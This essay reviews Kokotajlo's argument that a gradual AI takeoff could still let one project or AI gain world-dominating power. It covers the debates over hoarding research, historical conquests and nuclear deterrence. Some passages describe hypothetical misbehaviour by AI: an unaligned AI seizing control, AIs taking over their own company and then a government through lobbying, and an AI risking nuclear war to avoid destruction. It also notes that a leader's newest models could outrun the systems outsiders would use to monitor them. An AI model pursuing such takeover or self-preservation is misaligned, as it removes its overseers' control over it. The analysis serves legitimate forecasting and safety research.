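# Kokotajlo's argument that a soft AI takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage

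## The takeoff debate and Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. People have long disagreed about whether it will be sudden or gradual, and whether it will leave one party in charge of everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single project (any company, government programme or coalition that develops AI as one unit) might get to dictate the future. His term for the lead it would need, decisive strategic advantage (DSA), is now the usual one. It means technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination, whether or not the holder uses them. How large they must be depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have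 been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

In the older picture, usually credited to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project builds an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at the research, and this feedback loop, called an intelligence explosion, carries the project past everyone else before they can react. Yudkowsky defended a view of this kind in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) reports that Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years. Bostrom's argument depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of his chapter, reports that the leaders in his historical examples were ahead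 by a few months to a few years. If the takeoff is shorter than that, the leader can finish before the runner-up has properly started.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), became the best-known advocate of the gradual view with his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. A doubling now takes about 25 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. His main reason for expecting a gradual takeoff was that before anyone builds an astonishing AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes a great deal. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

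Many people concluded that gradual AI progress would prevent any one project from gaining a decisive advantage. They reasoned that if many projects advance together, the leader is only ever slightly ahead. Knowledge also spreads through trade and theft, and if one project starts to look dangerous, the others can combine against it.

Christiano had set out the economics behind this in a guest passage for Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or alliance. A small group with a head start still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. It also has good reason to sell its technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it. In war, fear of arming an enemy can outweigh that, but then alliances form and share what they have until at most a handful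 of factions remain. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion underneath that even then it would have only a modest fraction of total output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

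Historical evidence seems to support his view. The Industrial Revolution made a few countries immensely powerful, but none of them gained control over the others.

### Granting the slogan

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the gradual picture of AI progress but disputed the conclusions people drew from it. He posted the essay on 23 August, about a week after hearing Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo calls a future of that kind, with continuous progress spread over many projects, a "soft takeoff". He judged, without a formal calculation, that even in such a future there was a 30% or greater chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a DSA. He called the essay an argument by analogy to historical cases and hoped it would be,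 at best, one argument among many.

Kokotajlo's main fear was that an unaligned AI inside the leading project, one with goals its developers never intended, might take over the world. He was less worried about conquest by a company or a government. A project that aligned its AI might well have the same power and choose not to use it for conquest. It could, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects to build artificial general intelligence. He therefore focused on the ability to dominate and left aside who would want to. If the leading project has that ability, it matters a great deal whether its AI is aligned, and the other projects may be too weak to correct a mistake.

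His argument requires that a lead of some number of years be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that one project be able to build up a lead that long.

For the size of the lead he borrowed a device from chess. Elo ratings turn the difference between two players into a forecast of the result. With a difference of *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

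where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. At 400 points this comes to 10/11, or about 91%, which Kokotajlo rounded to a 90% chance of winning. He then rated countries and alliances by their ability to make war. He guessed that the Axis powers in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which by the formula gives them an expected score of 15%: likely losers, but no sure thing. Germany in 1939 he put some 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. Differences add up on this scale, so Germany against Luxembourg is at least 800 points, or 99%.

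The ratings are Kokotajlo's impressions of history put on a scale, since nobody can replay 1939 a few hundred times to estimate them. The scale lets him define "could take over the world" as having about ten-to-one odds of beating everyone else at once, and compare countries that never met. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, if moved back in time whole, would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

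Claim 1 generalises from that case. In its Elo form (which he called 1A), it holds that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state of the day has stood 400 or more points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. In plain words (1B), a single state could several times have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years before. He argued that new warships and aircraft quickly made old ones worthless, that small, technologically advanced nations had beaten large empires, and that a few great powers had divided most of the globe between them. He said that he was no historian but felt fairly confident, and the claim needs more checking than he gave it. If the claim holds, it explains why nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution, since the great powers had large enough leads over most of humanity but not over each other.

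Claim 2 carries the 30 years over to AI. If everything moves 10 times faster, 3 years of lead contain as much progress as 30 years did in the industrial era. If everything moves 100 times faster, 0.3 years (between three and four months) will do. How much a given lead is worth therefore depends heavily on where in Christiano's range the world ends up:

| Lead over the nearest rival | At 10 times the pace | At 30 times | At 60 times | At 100 times |
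|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 180 years | 300 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years | 100 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| 0.3 years | 3 years | 9 years | 18 years | 30 years |

A three-year lead meets the 30-year threshold throughout the range, but a 0.3-year lead meets it only at the very top.

### How one project could get that far ahead

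When Kokotajlo said that a DSA was plausible, people repeatedly objected that a project would need more power to innovate than the rest of the world combined in order to take it over. He would answer that a superintelligence might have that much power. They replied that the rest of the world would also be going through an intelligence explosion, and a faster one than any single project could manage. They argued that one project could pull away only if it was already out-innovating everyone else before the explosion began, which they found hard to believe.

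Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which several projects do research, each making discoveries at its own rate. Each project decides which discoveries to make public and which to hoard for its own use. Every project can use all the public discoveries and its own hoard.

In an invented example, the leader makes 12 innovations a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and all of them publish half. The public pool then grows by 51 a year, with 6 from the leader and 45 from the rivals. Each year the leader gains the use of 57 innovations, the 51 public ones and the 6 it hoarded, while each rival gains 56, the 51 public ones and its own 5. After five years the leader can use 285 innovations and each rival 280. Yet the leader made only 12 of the world's 102 innovations a year, less than an eighth of the total.

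The public pool drops out of the comparison because everyone has it. The gap between two projects grows each year by

(innovations the leader hoards) − (innovations the rival hoards),

and the rest of the world's output appears nowhere in that expression. So the people Kokotajlo was arguing with had set the bar too high. A leader does not have to out-innovate the world. It has to out-hoard each rival taken singly, while living off public research like everyone else. It doesn't even have to be the best at research: a project that made 8 innovations a year and published none would hoard more than the one that made 12 and published half.

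However, if the nine rivals in the example pooled their secrets, they would have 96 innovations a year against the leader's 57. Kokotajlo himself noted that the other projects together have the larger pool. In the model, the leader has an advantage only while the others keep secrets from one another, and objections about trade and coalitions are based on this condition.

Kokotajlo thought that adding the intelligence explosion would strengthen the result, because a project with more innovations to use should innovate faster and so widen its lead. If two projects hoard the same share of what they discover, and each discovers at a rate proportional to what it can already use, the gap between them grows exponentially. But that gap is measured in innovations, while Claim 2 is about a gap in years. He moved from one to the other without comment, and withdrew that step in January 2021.

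The model also assumes that publication is a choice, but secrets often get out without anyone deciding to publish them. Kokotajlo listed three ways this happens: leaks, spies, and selling or using a technology in a form that others can easily copy. His last two claims address these.

Claim 3 is that leaks and successful spying will not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. Kokotajlo expected their rate to be only a bit higher than today's, because even a soft takeoff would still involve human staff in human institutions, using more or less the same internet. If a project's important secrets take three years to reach its rivals, whatever the pace of research, then in the industrial era the leader would be three years ahead in the technology it hoards. With research going ten times faster, the same delay would put it thirty years ahead by the industrial era's pace, even if secrecy had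 not improved. Kokotajlo was unsure about this claim, since AI might make spying either easier or harder, and he wished that somebody would study the question in depth. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb.

Claim 4 is that the pressure to earn money will not speed up 10 to 100 times either. A project that hoards everything has little to sell, so someone else has to pay for it. Kokotajlo observed that AI companies already went years without a profit. His example was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he understood to be losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason why a leading project could not survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government while limiting leaks enough for its lead to grow.

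This seems the shakier of the two. DeepMind's losses in 2019 show that a rich parent company will tolerate years of spending in an economy growing at a few percent a year. They are weak evidence about an economy growing many times faster, where money spent on a silent project could have earned very high returns elsewhere. Government funding supports his argument better, since a state can tax the boom without taking part in it.

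An obvious objection to both claims is that no industrial power took over the world by hoarding its technology. Britain tried, with laws against letting its early industrial technology out of the country, and failed. Kokotajlo argued that this was because a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) elaborates that industrial spies had decades to steal from an entire economy, while in a soft takeoff a single corporation can hold the ideas and its rivals have only years or months to steal them.

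Near the end of the 2019 essay, Kokotajlo sketched how such a takeoff might unfold. Early in the transition, the leading AI companies "go quiet". Several of them get enormous investments, or governments nationalise them and give them practically unlimited funds. They keep reading the research that others publish but stop sharing their own. Research speeds up everywhere, but most at the leading project, which is one year ahead of the second-best, a gap he thought normal for technology projects. Midway through the transition, some mix of spying, selling and leaks cuts the lead to six months. By then, he wrote, progress is so fast that six months is equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, and it is "at least reasonably likely" that the leader could take over the world if it chose.

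The arithmetic is wrong, because six months at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution equals 5 to 50 years, not 15 to 150. Reaching 15 to 150 would require a lead of eighteen months or a pace 30 to 300 times that of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo may have assumed that a takeoff speeds up as it goes, so that by the middle its pace exceeds the slogan's range of 10 to 100 times, but he didn't argue for that.

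The slip matters because it changes how fast the takeoff must be for a six-month lead to reach the 30-year threshold. The required pace is 60 times that of the Industrial Revolution, not the 20 times that Kokotajlo's figures imply. If every multiple between 10 and 100 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of reaching the threshold falls from about 70% to about 22%. The original one-year lead reaches it at 30 times the pace, which has a little over a 50% chance. The scenario still works, but under narrower conditions than he described. Either the takeoff must be near the fast end of Christiano's range, or the leader must keep more of its head start than Kokotajlo assumed.

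### Smooth progress and concentrated power

None of this requires a sudden jump. In the toy model, every project advances at a steady pace and the world's total innovations grow in a straight line, but the leader gains an advantage from the innovations it keeps to itself. Before the essay, people who expected gradual progress also tended to expect a balance of power. Kokotajlo treated these as separate questions. How smooth progress is depends on how much each new system improves on the one before, while how concentrated power becomes depends on who can use those systems and how long others have to wait for them. This distinction holds even if his case for a 30% chance fails on its history or its economics.

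Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, used this in an October 2019 essay on misconceptions about continuous takeoff. He preferred "continuous" to "slow" or "soft" because he thought calendar time mattered less than whether a single project suddenly jumps ahead of what people would expect from past progress. Continuous progress can be quick. Barnett's example was software that generates pictures of faces, which went from crude black-and-white images in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018, with each paper adding a little to the last.

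One of the misconceptions on his list was that AI could create a large difference in power only through a discontinuity. He wrote that a nation or corporation might also pull far ahead in a continuous takeoff, and he referred readers to Kokotajlo's essay. His own example was the rifle, which as far as he could tell got slightly better every decade without a sudden jump, yet gave countries rich enough to manufacture it a large advantage over those that could not. The example is good support for the claim that a large advantage doesn't require a discontinuity. It gives less support to a DSA, since several European states had rifles at the same time and continued to check one another's power.

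Barnett also hoped that continuous progress would make AI easier to control, which fits poorly with the essay he was recommending. He reasoned that if each new AI is only slightly better than the ones before it, developers can use the earlier ones to monitor it, and can shut down systems that misbehave as they appear. This might still work inside a project that has stopped sharing its work, because the project can use last month's model to monitor this month's. Governments and rival companies would have only what is public and what they had kept to themselves, and the leader's newest AI could be well beyond any system they could use to check it.

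## Is a thirty-year technological lead enough to conquer the world?

Kokotajlo gave four bullet points in support of Claim 1, that at several points in history the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. Two of them concern weapons. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, that those steamships were obsolete about a decade later, and that the pattern continued through the Dreadnought (the British battleship of 1906) into modern times. By "obsolete" he meant that a single new ship could defeat the entire combined fleet of old ones. He thought aircraft followed the same pattern, and that in a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, the newer ones would win until they ran out of ammunition.

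The other two concern empires. His only evidence in 2019 that small, advanced nations had defeated large ones was the note "See: Colonialism". He also thought any great power of 1910, or the United States, could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had stood aside, and that the same was true forty years earlier and forty years later.

The first pair is good evidence about ships and planes, but winning a war takes more than better machines. The second pair has exceptions. In 1950, forty years after 1910, Britain had just left India and Chinese troops were driving American-led forces back down the Korean peninsula. Ethiopia beat Italy at Adwa in 1896, partly with rifles and artillery from Europe. Claim 1 requires only several occasions in 300 years, so a few exceptions don't refute it, but they suggest that better weapons give less of an advantage against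 an opponent who can buy some of the same weapons or has a very large army.

### Germany in 1910 and America in Afghanistan

A reader commenting under the essay criticized the thought experiment in which the Germany of 1939 arrives in the world of 1910. The reader wrote that Europe would fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but that the tanks would run out of petrol and Germany's ability to make war would collapse almost at once. Germany in 1939 did not have enough fuel, munitions and other industrial inputs in reserve to finish the conquests it was beginning, and it relied on foreign trade for the rest. Until 1941 much of that trade was with the Soviet Union, and Tsarist Russia could not have supplied the same goods. The factories of 1910 also could not have produced fuel and steel in the quantity or quality that a 1939 army used.

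Kokotajlo agreed that the German economy would collapse, but replied that the army would take western Europe first and could then use its industry. If that failed, Germany could reorganise its economy in a year or two and conquer the world afterwards. When the reader repeated that neither the stocks nor the European industry would have been enough, Kokotajlo called himself "just an armchair general" and conceded that the reader might be right.

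The reader also recommended Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*, a history of military logistics, for the point that armies before the First World War lived largely by foraging and using captured equipment. By 1914 guns and railways had become so specialised that an army could no longer rely on captured supplies. So the more advanced an army is, the more it depends on an equally advanced economy. This is a real problem for the time-travel version of Claim 1, but a smaller one for an AI project, whose suppliers are its contemporaries. However, a project whose designs are decades ahead of everyone's factories would have something like Germany's trouble with steel.

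The reader's other case was the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war with the Soviet Union that ended in 1989, and the reader considered this roughly a thirty-year gap. The United States also had every other kind of overwhelming advantage, but the invasion was still a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

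Whether a lead is enough depends on what counts as winning. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban out of Kabul within weeks, roughly as an Elo rating for war would predict, but the United States could not build a government that lasted. The ratings don't measure the ability to hold a country afterwards, so a conqueror that needs the population to cooperate may need far more than a 400-point margin.

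### How large the conqueror is to begin with

A more serious objection, from another commenter, is that the thirty-year figure comes from the most powerful states of their day, which were already not far from the rest of the world in size. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double almost seventeen times to match the rest of the world. The commenter argued that if a project is three doublings away from taking over, the interesting question is how it grew through all the earlier doublings, which a thirty-year lead doesn't explain.

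If size alone decided the matter, closing the gap would take seventeen doublings, which at today's 25 years each would require a lead of roughly 425 years. Three years at 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution is equivalent to only 300 years. A project with a hundred times the budget would still be ten doublings short.

Kokotajlo answered that he had been thinking of a large country that grows quickly through AI, and that this would still be a soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage. But he also held that a corporation or a rogue AI could do it. The commenter was unimpressed by the large-country version because a group almost as big as the world can always take it over, as everyone on Earth minus one person could do tomorrow. The commenter understood the worry about AI to be that something tiny might take over. Another participant objected that an AI-enabled conquest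 by the United States would be bad enough, whether or not the danger was unique to AI.

Kokotajlo conceded that smaller conquerors would need a longer lead and said he should think about how much longer. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. Another reader had noticed a related gap in the argument. Claim 1 is about nations, but the project that hoards its secrets may be one company in an otherwise ordinary country, so the right comparison would be a single company sent back thirty years. That reader thought Kokotajlo's conclusion still held, but nobody in the discussion worked through the case.

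Kokotajlo did not accept income as the measure of how close someone is to taking over. He replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. The commenter agreed that income and power are different things, but thought they were closer together in a modern economy, where so much can be bought. He also doubted that AI companies had a larger share of the world's military power than of its spending.

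### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small European expeditions that conquered far larger opponents. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay does not mention Cortés.

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan, a capital of more than 200,000 people, then marched back to the coast and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520 with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and defeated 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

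Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him hostage and gave orders through him. Later he ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish had completed their conquest by 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque aimed instead to give Portugal control of trade between strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. In 1506 he helped the king plan to seize those ports, and by 1513 he had largely carried out the plan. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were richer and more numerous, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

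Kokotajlo thought technology was only part of the explanation. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guessed, as a non-expert, that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Europeans had acquired through earlier conquests. They knew when they could break their word, and they split their opponents into factions and allied with some against the rest, even while fighting among themselves.

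Kokotajlo disputed the belief that a conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world combined, versions of which he had heard from Grace and Christiano, among others. In a later comment he called one version "the China argument": China is far more capable than any individual person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than a person to do so. His favourite counterexample was the conquistadors. If they are a good one, the objection about size is much weaker, and an AI could make up for a small budget with better plans, better software for drones and missile defence, and human allies who follow its advice.

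Barnett objected that the essay had left out disease, the main cause. In his reading of the historians, Old World diseases destroyed the American empires, and European technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and the Europeans lacked quinine.

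Kokotajlo's main reply was that even if disease had cut the Americans' strength by 90%, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one, and its victory would still be astonishing. Barnett didn't think strength fell in proportion to population, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people, along with its chain of command, has more or less stopped functioning. Kokotajlo answered that the losses at the time were probably nearer half, that Cortés had already seized the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox struck, and that disease didn't help Afonso. Barnett replied that Afonso took ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo pointed out that Malacca was a city-state with a much larger population and army than Afonso's.

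For a while, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He removed it after reading three history books, which he said supported his original claims. He had invited someone with no stake in the argument to do this reading, but eventually did it himself. One of the books, Charles Mann's *1493*, was among those Barnett had cited for the opposite view. Another was apparently William Prescott's history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, written in the 1840s, long before historians gave disease as much weight as they do now.

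The native allies are a harder problem for the essay than smallpox. At Tenochtitlan there were between 80 and 200 of them for every Spaniard, so the army that took the city was about as large as the one defending it. This is one reason the historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), treats the story of a handful of Spaniards overthrowing an empire as a myth. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that recruiting the allies was the achievement, since the Spaniards ended up ruling them too. But that makes the conquest evidence that a small group can end up ruling a large coalition, without showing that it could win without one.

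Historians also dispute the essay's picture of a modest technological lead, some because they think the lead was larger and others because they think it was smaller. A military historian quoted by one commenter put Native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World. On this view, the decisive advantages were old ones such as horses, pikes and metal axes, many of which a Roman legion would have had. If so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are evidence of what an immense lead can do, but not of what a thirty-year lead can do. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans in Asia and Africa had no general military superiority in this period, and advanced largely by deferring to strong local rulers who cared more about land than sea. On that account, Afonso succeeded where his opponents had least reason to stop him. The same military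 historian added that Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, which suggests a large lead in the one kind of fighting that mattered there.

The cases show that the side with more resources doesn't always win, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a project with 1/100,000 of the world's resources and a lead of a few decades could conquer the rest of the world.

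### The threshold in 2025

Kokotajlo returned to the thirty-year figure in August 2025, while debating the AI researcher Tom Davidson in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He suggested that over the last century or so, a twenty-year lead in military technology had arguably been enough for a small nation like Israel to beat a large one like the United States. If twenty seemed too few, he wrote, "think 40". If AI progress ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years, more than either figure.

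The arithmetic is right this time, but the claim has changed. Israel has to beat one large country rather than the whole world, and it starts from a much smaller base than the great powers of Claim 1. He offered no new historical evidence for the lower figure. The new claim also fits poorly with his earlier doubts about whether the Estonia of 2020 could take over the world of 1970. That is also a fifty-year gap, though Estonia is smaller than Israel and the world is bigger than the United States.

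How much rides on the choice of threshold depends on the pace:

| Lead required, in years of ordinary progress | At 10 times the pace | At 30 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2025 figure) | 2 years | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| 30 (2019 figure) | 3 years | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| 40 (2025 fallback) | 4 years | 16 months | 4.8 months |
| 100 (guess for Estonia) | 10 years | 40 months | 1 year |

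At 100 times the pace, a project with a one-year lead meets even the Estonian standard. At 10 times, it meets none of them.

### Nuclear weapons

Nearly all of Kokotajlo's examples come from before 1945, when obsolete weapons were usually harmless. A hydrogen bomb from 1960 would destroy a city today as thoroughly as it would have then. If the Israel of 2025 went to war with the United States of 1975, it would face more than 25,000 nuclear warheads. Israel might win every air battle and still be destroyed, and Elo ratings don't account for a war that destroys both sides.

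Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed this limit in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. For as long as nuclear deterrence has existed, states have found it difficult to impose their political preferences fully on nuclear-armed rivals. Deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, argues that a decisive military advantage from AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. It also argues that the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage if AI technologies spread gradually through economies, as in the Industrial Revolution. That gradual path is close to Christiano's scenario, from which Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion.

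Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a large enough lead in AI would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, focuses on a counterforce attack, in which one side uses its own nuclear weapons to cripple the other's.

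Military analysts have been more tentative. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His example was a first cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind, but disabling an enemy's computers would not by itself locate all its submarines. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands, which would make world domination harder for anyone.

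*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes some scenarios in which deterrence survives and others in which it fails. The defender's problem is that weapons take a long time to build and replace. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the next generation of the American deterrent, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. An adversary whose research ran at ten times the normal pace would make 110 years of progress in those eleven years. However, the paper suggests that AI would also help the defender find new ways to retaliate, and that constant innovation could probably preserve some response the attacker would find unacceptable, at the risk of an arms race. That seems plausible for a defender a few weeks behind, but much less so for one whose AI is effectively decades behind,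 which is the case Kokotajlo has in mind.

Deterrence also works only on someone with something to lose. A government could lose its cities, but the unaligned AI that Kokotajlo worried about most might care only about its hardware and power supply. One commenter on his 2019 essay noted that an AI expecting its developers to destroy it could prefer a nuclear war it would probably lose to having no chance at all.

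The rivals could also act before their deterrent fails. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, warned in a 2018 World Economic Forum article that new AI capabilities might make people think they will lose if they hesitate. *The Manhattan Trap* also acknowledges that other states could use force or coercion to stop a superintelligence project before it succeeds. A leader six months away from becoming unbeatable would have to get through those months while its rivals still have working missiles.

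## Can one project keep its lead while the whole world speeds up?

A large enough lead must also last until the takeoff is well under way. But Christiano argued in the comments under Kokotajlo's 2019 essay that a project that hoards its innovations would lose ground.

In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project can use public innovations and its own secrets. Christiano pointed out that real companies also constantly pay to use each other's secrets. For example, a carmaker can't make its supplier's microchips, but it can buy them. A project that hoards its innovations can buy things too, but it has less money than a competitor that sells its technology and spends the earnings on developing more. He added that a project whose technology made it far more productive than everyone else could take over the world in the normal way, by selling products.

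Christiano thought AI companies could afford to lose money in 2019 because they made little of value and so gave up little by not trading. Once AI is transforming the economy, a project that refuses to sell would give up enormous sums, and he expected projects that trade to be "radically faster". He thought this would hold even if every innovation were public, because projects also need physical capital.

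Kokotajlo believed that AI research depends heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face. But Christiano thought that most progress came from computing power, energy, data and other software, and that their share would grow as AI became a larger part of the economy. A company might own more computing power than any single rival, but to own more than all of them together, it would need a large fraction of the world's spending. Christiano would then call it a coalition of states rather than a project.

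Kokotajlo agreed that projects that hoard their technology lose in the long run, but thought they could last long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Armies routinely hoard technology, and companies in competitive industries sometimes do. He expected that a company with astounding AI, apparently a few years from human level, would easily find investors to pay its bills until then. He also doubted that anyone could conquer the world by selling products, since a government would nationalise or tax the company, or others would copy it, first.

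Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought the investors would run out of money. He reasoned that if AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into AI research, and even Google could not keep up without short-term profits. Kokotajlo granted that whoever could afford the leading project one year would be poor compared with the people funding AI research the next year. For example, if the economy doubles every year, an investor who starts with 1% of the world's wealth and earns nothing on it will own an eighth of 1% three years later.

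His best answer was government funding, because a tax-funded project's budget rises with everyone else's. Christiano agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up. He objected to the idea that a company could do it.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that this concession had surprised him and that they might have been talking past each other. He had imagined a company taking over the American government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism, rather than fighting the United States. This would probably happen after AIs that the company had built or bought had taken over the company itself. The company would then have the resources of a major power without a war. But it would need an advantage in persuasion and politics, and a thirty-year lead in warships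 is not evidence of one.

### Coalitions

Kokotajlo considered whether other projects might unite against one that hoarded its research. He thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organize than a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few individuals. He also argued that a successful coalition would itself count as a project, and so could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

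Christiano asked why a coalition would be hard to form, or why a few people would control it. He expected such a coalition to look much like the world economy, where companies that trade already benefit from each other's knowledge.

Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would need an almost universal embargo to stop the leader from using the coalition's technology, and that anyone powerful enough to enforce one could annex the leading project or shut it down. A smaller coalition could keep secrets only by concentrating control in a few chief executives and boards. He added that the second to tenth most powerful countries could unite against the most powerful one but usually don't. He expected the projects to form two or three coalitions of almost equal strength.

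Kokotajlo's forecast of two or three nearly equal coalitions undermines his own conclusion, because they would check one another, much as the great powers did during the Industrial Revolution. His point that the leader could withhold its technology from the others is better, but Christiano replied that unless the leader can steal the others' technology, it has to buy it, and it has less money to do so because it isn't selling its own.

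A later commenter thought the world economy might become much more concentrated. Companies such as Google and OpenAI might grow fifty-fold while typical companies only doubled, and a board member at an AI company might then have more control over the future than any board member has today. A company could then become dominant by selling, as Christiano had said, with the rest of the economy funding its growth through purchases.

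### Selling access and keeping the method

Dai suggested a way for a company to make money from its AI while keeping the technology secret. The company can sell the use of its AI without handing over hardware or software that others could copy, and forbid customers to use it for AI research. Google already did something similar with its search engine, which anyone can use without learning how it works. Kokotajlo liked the idea because hoarding would then mean giving up much less income.

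The leading AI companies now work in roughly this way. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The company expected to burn through $45 billion this year and had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for just under three years at that rate. Kokotajlo had thought outside money could carry a leading project for about five years. Despite its large sales, OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that its rival Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. So investors will supply far more than DeepMind was losing in 2019, but they have been keenest on Anthropic, the company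 that dominates sales to businesses. This supports Christiano's view of where the money comes from.

The companies sell access but keep much of their research secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The companies have been somewhat more open about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing its figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity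 As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that AI companies rarely share such data. OpenAI's figures include an internal model, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The company can use the models it holds back, while customers can buy access only to the released ones.

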